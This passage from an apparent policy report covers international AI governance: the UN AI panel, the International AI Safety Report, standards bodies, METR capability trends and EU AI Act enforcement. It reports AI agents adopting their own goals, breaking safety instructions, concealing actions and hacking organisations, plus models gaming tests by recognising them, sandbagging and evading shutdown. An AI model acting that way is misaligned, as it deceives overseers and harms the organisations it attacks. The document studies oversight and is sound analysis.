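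An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose an agent forms a misaligned goal in 1 run in 100, has the skill to act on that goal half the time, and works in an environment with a gap it can use in 1 run in 100. If these chances are independent, all three conditions coincide in 1 run in 20,000. Now suppose a more capable agent always has the skill and can find a usable gap in 1 run in 10. The conditions then coincide in 1 run in 1,000, although the agent forms misaligned goals no more often than before. The brief likewise finds, without using numbers, that greater capability can help misaligned systems discover loopholes and conceal what they do.

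The panel's immediate inference from the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. Its more serious inference is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. If so, safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

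A single incident is enough to support the first inference, because the safeguards plainly failed. The second is about training methods in general, so it needs more evidence than one company's agents can provide. For that, the panel relies on wider research, including laboratory measurements of misalignment, which have their own weaknesses.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but makes no recommendations. At an event on the day the brief was published, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, according to The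 Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear was not very helpful.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief mainly blames the models for a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, it neglects the established remedy of corporate liability and treats company misconduct as a technical mystery. This is a good practical point, because a court could hold a company liable for poor security without first establishing what its AI agents were trying to do, which is very hard to prove.

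But the panel names poor security as the immediate lesson, and a permissive environment is one of the three conditions it lists. Better security at OpenAI wouldn't have changed the agents' goal. If the company had later sold agents with the same tendency, a customer with weaker security could have had the same problem.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, 30 nations agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to support a shared scientific assessment of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), came out in May 2024 and drew on 75 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries,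 the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The chair and writers decide what the report says. For the 2025 edition, the secretariat collected comments from civil society and industry leaders, and the chair and writers used them where they saw a need. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. Governments can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. Britain has some indirect influence, though, because it chose the chair and its institute organises the work.

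The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried about how severe it would be. This account is more useful to a government than the UN panel's "broad consensus" because it shows what experts disagree about.

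The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but found that they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), when a panel discussing the report that February asked what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to agents that can work for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with one another.

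The UN panel's September brief sounds more alarming, but it doesn't necessarily contradict that judgement, because the panel defines loss of control more broadly.

Agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's report cites the Safety Report for its account of alignment. United Nations University reports that a third group, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, has warned that tools for detecting AI deception are not keeping pace. Britain described Bengio as a member of that board too. The three groups may well be right, but a government should not count their warnings as three independent findings.

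*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) recommended two parallel assessments: a UN process that covered AI broadly and involved member states, and an independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. A similar arrangement now exists. The independent report would be a better check on the UN process if different people led them.

### What the climate panel does differently

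The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known scientific body of this kind, and it gives governments a much larger role.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023; commissioned by Britain | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Who controls the text | Its 40 members | The chair and writers | Scientists for the chapters; governments and scientists for the summary |
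| Time between main reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |

Governments help choose the questions that the IPCC examines, scientists write the chapters, and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists present, and a sentence is approved only if no government blocks it. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the chapters.

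The main benefit of having governments approve a text is that they find it hard to dispute afterward. In 2021 the IPCC's 195 member governments, including those of major oil exporters, accepted that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. If the United States and China both approved a statement that no known training method reliably stops AI agents from breaking instructions, treaty negotiators could start from that statement instead of arguing about whether the problem exists.

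Requiring governments to approve a report slows it down and sometimes leads to cuts. In 2014 governments removed figures from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the underlying report. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. Work on a six-year report published in 2026 would have begun two years before the release of ChatGPT. The United States, which had voted against the panel, could also have used a consensus rule to block a brief about an American company.

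The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise that the General Assembly did not adopt. An advisory council could have added footnotes recording dissent and amended the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each change. No single member could have blocked a sentence, but a two-thirds majority could still have removed sentences it found inconvenient.

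The present arrangement is better for urgent briefs, but approval might be worth the delay for a few definitions a treaty would need, such as what counts as loss of control, because states will have to agree on those anyway.

The UN panel could copy the IPCC's way of stating uncertainty without giving governments any power over its text. The IPCC uses fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. It also rates its confidence by the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. With such a scale, the September brief could have assigned high confidence to the finding that safeguards failed and lower confidence to the claim about training methods in general.

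### The dispute over independence

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* appeared in Tech Policy Press on 8 July, a week after the preliminary report. In it, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or governments. They say they do not doubt the members' integrity and have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They object that the panel asks for trust without giving outsiders the means to check.

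Money is one of their concerns. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The members' individual declarations of interest are not public either. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. They include Barral and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft, as Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* reported when the Secretary-General announced the list.

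Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's methods. The report warns that developers design the tests of their own systems, yet its own claims about capability rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It doesn't explain why it gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. It also smooths over disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate.

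The critics and their publisher disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection weakens the critics' argument, and the panel's members could disclose theirs just as easily.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have answered the criticism directly, but some of its statements are relevant. The preliminary report says that the panel had full discretion over the content and that members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN staff who helped draft it answered to the panel on content. In September the panel added that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

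These statements largely settle whether governments edit the text as they do at the IPCC, but they leave open the concerns about companies, donors and disagreements among members. In October Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's opacity among their main objections.

Their remedies include published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts, rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding that does not tie a donor to a particular report. They also want a written account of how the panel reaches conclusions and treats minority views. Most of these measures would have few drawbacks. Removing everyone with an industry connection would do more harm, because the panel would lose people who know how companies build and test models. Published declarations and withdrawal rules would limit conflicts of interest while keeping that knowledge on the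 panel.

### What a panel can learn without access

Unreleased AI models belong to their developers, and resolution 79/325 gives the panel no right to examine a model, read its training records or interview the people who built it.

The September brief shows how much a panel can do under these limits. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. Hugging Face was the victim and had its own reasons to establish what had happened, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR's review was meant to be brief and to cover specific questions, not to find the root cause. Many incidents have no outside victim, in which case the developer may be the only source.

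If developers had 20 serious incidents in a year and disclosed four, the panel might explain those four better than the companies did, but it could not distinguish that year from one with only four incidents. It therefore has no sound basis for estimating how often agents escape control, which supports its decision not to give a probability.

A panel can still interpret company disclosures more fully than the companies do. If a developer announces that a model is safe because it passed an alignment test, the panel can point to the evidence that models recognise such tests. It can also compare companies' descriptions of the same failure when their wording differs, and identify claims that nobody has supported with data. None of this requires access to a secret model. But the panel cannot supply facts that every company has withheld. Its industry members may know some of these facts, but confidentiality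 would usually prevent them from sharing them, and readers could not check a finding that relied on them.

National AI institutes could narrow this gap, because some of them test models before release. dpa-AFX reported that Guterres has encouraged experts from safety institutes and frontier laboratories to engage with the panel's brief. If their engagement remains voluntary, companies will still choose what to show. Governments could instead ask their institutes to give the panel summaries of all their pre-release tests, including those with unfavourable results, with commercial secrets removed. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins that September.

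## How technical standards committees have worked

A scientific panel can report that AI agents sometimes break instructions, but it doesn't write the test that a buyer or regulator would use. Standards committees write such tests for many other products. The two most important here are the ITU's standards arm and SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment. Both have published documents on AI, but a misaligned model could satisfy the best known of them.

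### From proposal to publication

SC 42 is part of JTC 1, a larger joint committee on information technology whose secretariat is at the American National Standards Institute in New York. JTC 1 follows the general rules in ISO/IEC's directives (2026) and adds some procedures of its own, set out in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023).

A national member such as the British Standards Institution can propose an international test, for example of whether AI agents stop when told to. So can another committee, SC 42's secretariat, the senior management of ISO or IEC, and some partner organisations. A company or government ministry that wants such a test has to persuade one of them to propose it.

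| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of participating members that vote; at least five must also supply experts | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | Consensus among its experts | As long as they need |
| Committee | National members comment | Consensus, in the chair's judgement | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
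| Enquiry | All national members may vote | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national members may vote on the final text | The same as for enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

Participating members are the national bodies that have signed up for active work in the committee, and each has one vote. Abstentions and votes against without stated reasons don't count. Consensus requires the chair to hear any sustained objection and try to resolve it, but it does not require unanimity.

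A draft can meet one of the two conditions at the enquiry stage and fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for the draft and 10 against, which meets the two-thirds requirement. If six other national bodies also vote for it, 10 of the 36 votes are negative, or about 28 per cent, and the draft fails because the limit is 25 per cent. If ten others vote for it instead, the negative share is exactly 25 per cent and the draft passes. Neither the United States nor China could therefore block an alignment standard alone, but either could with enough allies. Either could also ignore a published standard, since ISO standards are not binding by themselves.

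With one committee draft and the usual voting periods, the fixed steps take up to 44 weeks, not counting time spent drafting or answering comments. To save time, a committee can skip the committee stage, as well as the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body, puts the whole process at 9 to 36 months. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year.

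Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a draft test does not count towards the limit. This is sensible for most products. But judging by the national AI institutes' difficulties with joint testing, an alignment test would need a great deal of this work, and the models would keep changing during the uncounted time.

### Nine months at the ITU

The ITU's members are states, but companies can pay to join its study groups and contribute drafts. The ITU can work quickly. It took just under nine months to complete recommendation F.748.44, which deals with benchmarks for foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the project entered the work programme on 19 June 2024, the study group consented to the text on 24 January 2025, and final approval followed on 16 March.

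F.748.44 went through the "alternative approval process", which the ITU uses for technical texts without regulatory consequences. Once a study group consents, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the ITU approves the text without a vote. Texts with regulatory consequences go through a slower process in which governments make the final decision. The ITU can approve a benchmark through the faster process, but probably not a pass mark that would keep models off the market.

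Few outsiders could have examined the benchmark in time, because the ITU restricted access to the draft its study group considered. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports criticism that the ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough and let through weak or politically motivated proposals. Several important participants, including some large American companies, have dropped out as a result. The paper presents ISO and IEC as preferable for AI, but notes that they are slow and keep most of their standards behind a paywall.

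### What a company has to do

Three documents come closest to alignment.

| Document | What a company does to conform | Who checks | Could a misaligned model get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Runs a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Usually an outside certification firm | Yes, because the certificate covers the company's procedures |
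| ISO/IEC 23894, 2023 | Nothing compulsory, as it is guidance on managing AI risk | Nobody has to | Yes, because it contains no test to pass |
| ITU F.748.44, 2025 | Tests the model's abilities, reliability and robustness | The company or a testing laboratory | Yes, if the model is capable and its faults do not show in the tests |

ISO/IEC 42001 works like the older ISO standards for quality and information security. A company decides which of its activities the system covers, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and possible effects of its AI systems, and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking a system before release, keeping logs, and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company can leave out a control if it explains why. It must also audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

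Suppose a developer decides that its agent must stop on command in at least 48 of 50 trials. The agent recognises that it is being tested and stops every time. An auditor can confirm that the developer set a criterion, ran the trials and kept the records, and can grant the certificate even if the agent often refuses to stop when customers use it. The standard does not set the pass mark, the number of trials or the conditions, and an alignment standard would depend on those choices.

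Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Eighteen months later, its model Mythos 5 acted against real organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic may still have fully deserved its certificate, since the standard does not guarantee how a model will behave in a test run by another organisation. The records and corrective action it requires can still help a company learn from such an incident.

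ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance for AI. It describes how a company can identify risks, estimate their likelihood and consequences, decide which are acceptable, treat the others and monitor the results. A company that follows it carefully may well consider a loss-of-control risk it would otherwise have overlooked. But each company decides how much risk to accept, and the document gives no method for estimating how likely a model is to pursue the wrong goal.

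F.748.44 comes closer to testing a model. According to ITU's contents page, it sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and describes both automated and manual evaluation. None of the headings mentions alignment, deception or human control. A robustness test could catch some failures of alignment, such as the agent that kept going to the coin's old position, if the testers happened to change the right condition. It would be much less likely to catch a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Four of the six requirements concern ability, so a very capable model could score well on them whatever goals it pursued.

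The ITU has since widened its coverage. In March 2025 it approved at least six AI standards in the same series, including one on evaluating AI agents, according to AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38*. That December it approved F.748.77, a more general framework for assessing foundation models, and published it three months later. The ITU lists SC 42 as a liaison on the framework. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) reports that it covers performance, reliability and security.

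### Who does the work

National members send experts to ISO and IEC working groups, where they take part as individuals, not as representatives of their country. Most need an employer who will pay for their time, which favours large companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) had an advisory group that included two standards specialists from Microsoft, one with the title of national standards officer. Few alignment researchers have jobs that pay them to work on standards. A non-profit scientific society can apply to join a working group directly, but it gets no vote and cannot lead a project.

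Company experts bring useful knowledge but also a conflict of interest, as they did in the ozone and banking bodies. Independent researchers would be most useful during drafting, when the group decides what to measure, because by the enquiry stage members mostly choose whether to accept or reject the draft.

Chinese institutions have made a sustained effort at the ITU. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, supporters of F.748.44 launched an initiative to build a testing system around it. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that work. The ITU also started a Chinese-led group on AI in robots and other physical machines, and a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Backers of the identity group include Huawei, China Mobile, the French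 company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. This partly fits Krasner's view that powerful states shape international standards, but it also matters who takes part. American companies could have contributed to the benchmark, but many chose to work elsewhere. The ITU's record lists four editors for F.748.44 but not their employers, so it doesn't show whether the text follows anyone's existing tests, or whose.

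Chinese involvement is partly an advantage for alignment, because the network of national AI institutes has no Chinese member. But a test written without the main American developers may not suit their models, and they would have less reason to use it.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, at the same summit. The commission held its first meeting on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members, who divide as follows.

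| Where the members come from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | 61% |
| National governments | 8 | 18% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 6 | 14% |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 | 5% |
| Industry associations | 1 | 2% |
| Universities | 0 | 0% |

The companies include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as a cheese maker, a steel producer and two drug companies. ZTE is the only Chinese company, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat. No member works as an alignment researcher, although Anthropic, which employs Jack Clark, one of the members, also employs many alignment researchers.

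More than 45 organisations and experts objected to the membership of the AI for Good Global Commission in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) dates to 9 July. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, and for an explanation of how the Commission's role differs from that of the UN scientific panel and other UN initiatives. Most of the signatories work on human rights, press freedom or digital access, so giving them seats would help people harmed by AI systems to be heard but would add little knowledge of how to test a model for deception. The Commission would have to recruit safety researchers separately. More members will join, according to the Commission's pages.

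The AI for Good Global Commission has no power to make rules, so the missing expertise matters less than it would in a standards committee. Its *Strategic Overview* gives its purpose as finding practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Several members of the AI for Good Commission run companies that develop AI models, and they could still help with alignment by promising to let outside laboratories test those models.

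### The arithmetic of pace

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from METR, find that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task, usually in software, takes a skilled person, and count a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. After *m* months, the length has grown by a factor of

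2^(*m* / 3.6).

| Time | What a standards body does in it | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | The ITU approves F.748.44 | 2.5 | Nearly 6 times |
| 12 months | A quick ISO project | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 36 months | The usual limit for an ISO project | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 60 months | The longest a new ISO standard can go before its first review | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

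These figures assume that the rate stays steady for several years, which is a strong assumption. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would bring that to 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, and nobody has tested models on tasks that long.

The rate has not been steady. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. Over 36 months, the first rate multiplies task length by about 48 and the second by about 330. Small errors also compound quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a doubling time 10 per cent longer than 3.6 months would reduce the thousandfold increase to about 550-fold.

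Critics doubt that the trend describes real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. At OpenAI, that task length also grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. METR's figure of 27 hours uses a lower success rate, which explains some of the gap, but Naam finds a large gap even when both use 80 per cent. If Naam is right, AI in ordinary offices changes more slowly than the table suggests. But a test in a technical standard is itself a benchmark, with tasks that a laboratory can mark, so it may still go out of date at close to METR's rate.

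Longer tasks give an agent more steps in which to break an instruction and more time between human checks, though they do not make the model itself less aligned. When the ITU approved F.748.44, models could manage tasks of about an hour. A test of whether an agent respects its limits during an hour's work provides little evidence about whether it will do so on a job that would take a person most of a week.

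### Faster routes and what they cost

ISO and IEC have types of document that are quicker to publish, for subjects that are still developing. A committee can publish a technical specification after an eight-week vote, without the enquiry stage. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must still approve it, but national bodies outside the committee do not vote, and a quarter of all votes can no longer block it. In the earlier example of 20 votes for and 10 against, the text would pass as a technical specification but might fail as a full standard.

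A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority, so 16 votes to 14 would be enough. The committee can write the specification itself or adopt a document that another organisation has published. If it adopts one, the chair can start the vote. Voting takes eight weeks, and at METR's rate the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 40 per cent in that time. The specification lasts for at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

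This would be a practical way to gain wider recognition for the testing practices that national AI institutes have agreed among themselves, but a narrow majority may not include the countries whose companies need to comply. ISO and IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject. That is useful while researchers disagree about how to measure alignment, but a developer could choose the specification its model passes.

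A committee can also keep a standard as a database, or appoint a maintenance agency to update it often. For alignment, the members could take their time agreeing on what a test must measure and how laboratories report results, and let the agency replace tasks that models had learned to recognise. This would give a few specialists the power to make changes that could decide whether a product passed. Members could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by reviewing its changes each year. Secret test questions would need a separate arrangement, since standards are public.

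Publishing a standard faster will not help if nobody revises it. After a standard's first review, an ISO committee can confirm it for up to 12 more years. The committee may start a revision at any time, but it cannot use the simple correction procedure to update information that has merely become outdated.

### Rules or paperwork

The best argument for taking standards seriously is that governments can agree on them when they cannot agree on a treaty. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the Geneva summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi called standards the most practical place to begin. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, said that international standards give companies credibility and market access and make them easier to finance.

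A legislature can later refer to a standard in a law, as the EU intends to do with the European standards for its AI Act. World trade rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A committee's choice of test can therefore affect companies in countries that took no part in the decision.

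Critics can reply that AI standards mostly certify paperwork, and on alignment, the three documents above support that view. The number of standards makes this worse. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and find that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. A company that wants a certificate to show customers can also look for an easy one.

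Both arguments are sound. Committees have a well-tested way to spread a specification across borders, but they do not yet have a specification of alignment to spread. Their existing work still has some value, because an auditor who checks for logs and incident records makes it harder for a company to lose the evidence after something goes wrong. But trade rules and contracts can give a weak test as much force as a strong one. A government that wanted a stricter test might then have to show why the international one was inadequate, which would require better evidence about measuring alignment than researchers now have.

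## What binding rules and reporting schemes have enforced

The European Union made law for the most capable models before a standards committee had agreed on a test of alignment. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the models' developers, examine the models and fine the companies. By early December it had sent questions but had not fined anyone for a misaligned model. The Council of Europe's human rights treaty and the reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 both require less.

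### Duties under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers of these models must address.

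The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the law, though signing is not conclusive proof. Any other company has to show compliance in a different way.

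OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

### How the Code treats loss of control

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is about to release an agent that writes software. It must first identify the agent's risks, including four that the Code makes compulsory to consider. One is loss of control, which means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues name misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause. The developer then describes how the harm could happen. For example, the agent might copy its login details to another machine and keep running after its operator has cancelled the job.

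Next the developer tests the agent with methods that are at least state of the art. Some tests must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour they were not looking for. The developer also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it, so its drafters knew about evaluation awareness. They ask developers to show that results hold outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test differs from real use, but they give no method for correcting a result that awareness has distorted.

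The developer then decides by its own written criteria whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose the next level begins when an agent can complete 100-hour tasks, and this agent can complete only 27-hour tasks. In testing, the agent also ignored an order to stop in 1 run out of 200. The developer can leave that failure out of the level's definition, because the Code requires levels to describe capabilities and makes propensities optional. The developer must still consider the failure in its overall judgement and allow a safety margin, but no rule sets an acceptable rate of ignored orders.

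If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed with development, use or sale until it has added safeguards and assessed the agent again. If the risk is acceptable, the developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that justifies the decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. In the report, the developer also states which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification.

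The AI Office receives the report by the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if it believes the company is acting in good faith. It therefore has no routine chance to approve or reject a model before it goes on sale.

After release, the developer must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not train on their tests without permission. It must also report serious incidents by these deadlines:

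| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that does not notice what its agents are doing faces no deadline.

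AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens two of the Code's main documents to the safety policies and model descriptions that leading companies already publish. Where the Code matches existing practice, high compliance would be weak evidence that it had any effect, a problem Downs and colleagues warned about in treaties generally. The Code also calls for fixed deadlines, access to a model's least protected version, and reports without commercial redactions, which is more than most companies had offered.

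### Standards that came late

Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but following the Code gives no such presumption. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and they missed the original 2025 deadline. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in September 2025, while the Commission was considering a pause in the law, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, insisted that the standards had to be ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

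The rules for general-purpose models went ahead because they relied on the Code. The way it was drafted is useful evidence for other international bodies. Nine named chairs and vice-chairs, supported by working groups, finished a document on loss of control in about nine months, while committees spent years on tests for narrower products. The experts worked faster partly because they did not define what counts as a pass.

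### Powers to inspect and fine

The AI Office can demand documents and information, and if these are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for providers of general-purpose models go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can also be fined just for refusing a request, misleading the regulator or blocking an evaluation.

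A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it when evaluating the model. The Commission can also ask for the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can get as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

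The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters for alignment because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass. Switching off the logging would not stop a model from recognising a test. No other international body has a comparable right.

Using these powers requires people who can run such an evaluation. When the Commission announced the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it planned to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. It gave no separate figure for technical staff. Only one of the five planned units was for AI safety, and the others covered regulation, innovation, robotics and socially useful applications.

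The Office makes up for this with outside help. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks and advise on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission. The members include Bengio, and Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, so the panel has people who study misalignment professionally. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. When choosing an evaluator, it must consider any contract that person had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it will rule out some of the most experienced testers, because developers are often their clients.

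### The first test of the powers

On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking by AI agents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

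The first formal requests for information followed in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to the 24th, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to the 29th. The Commission sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In another, it asked developers of very advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. The Commission can therefore put binding questions to developers in both leading countries, which neither the G7 nor the network of national AI institutes can do.

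On 9 October the expert panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the two companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

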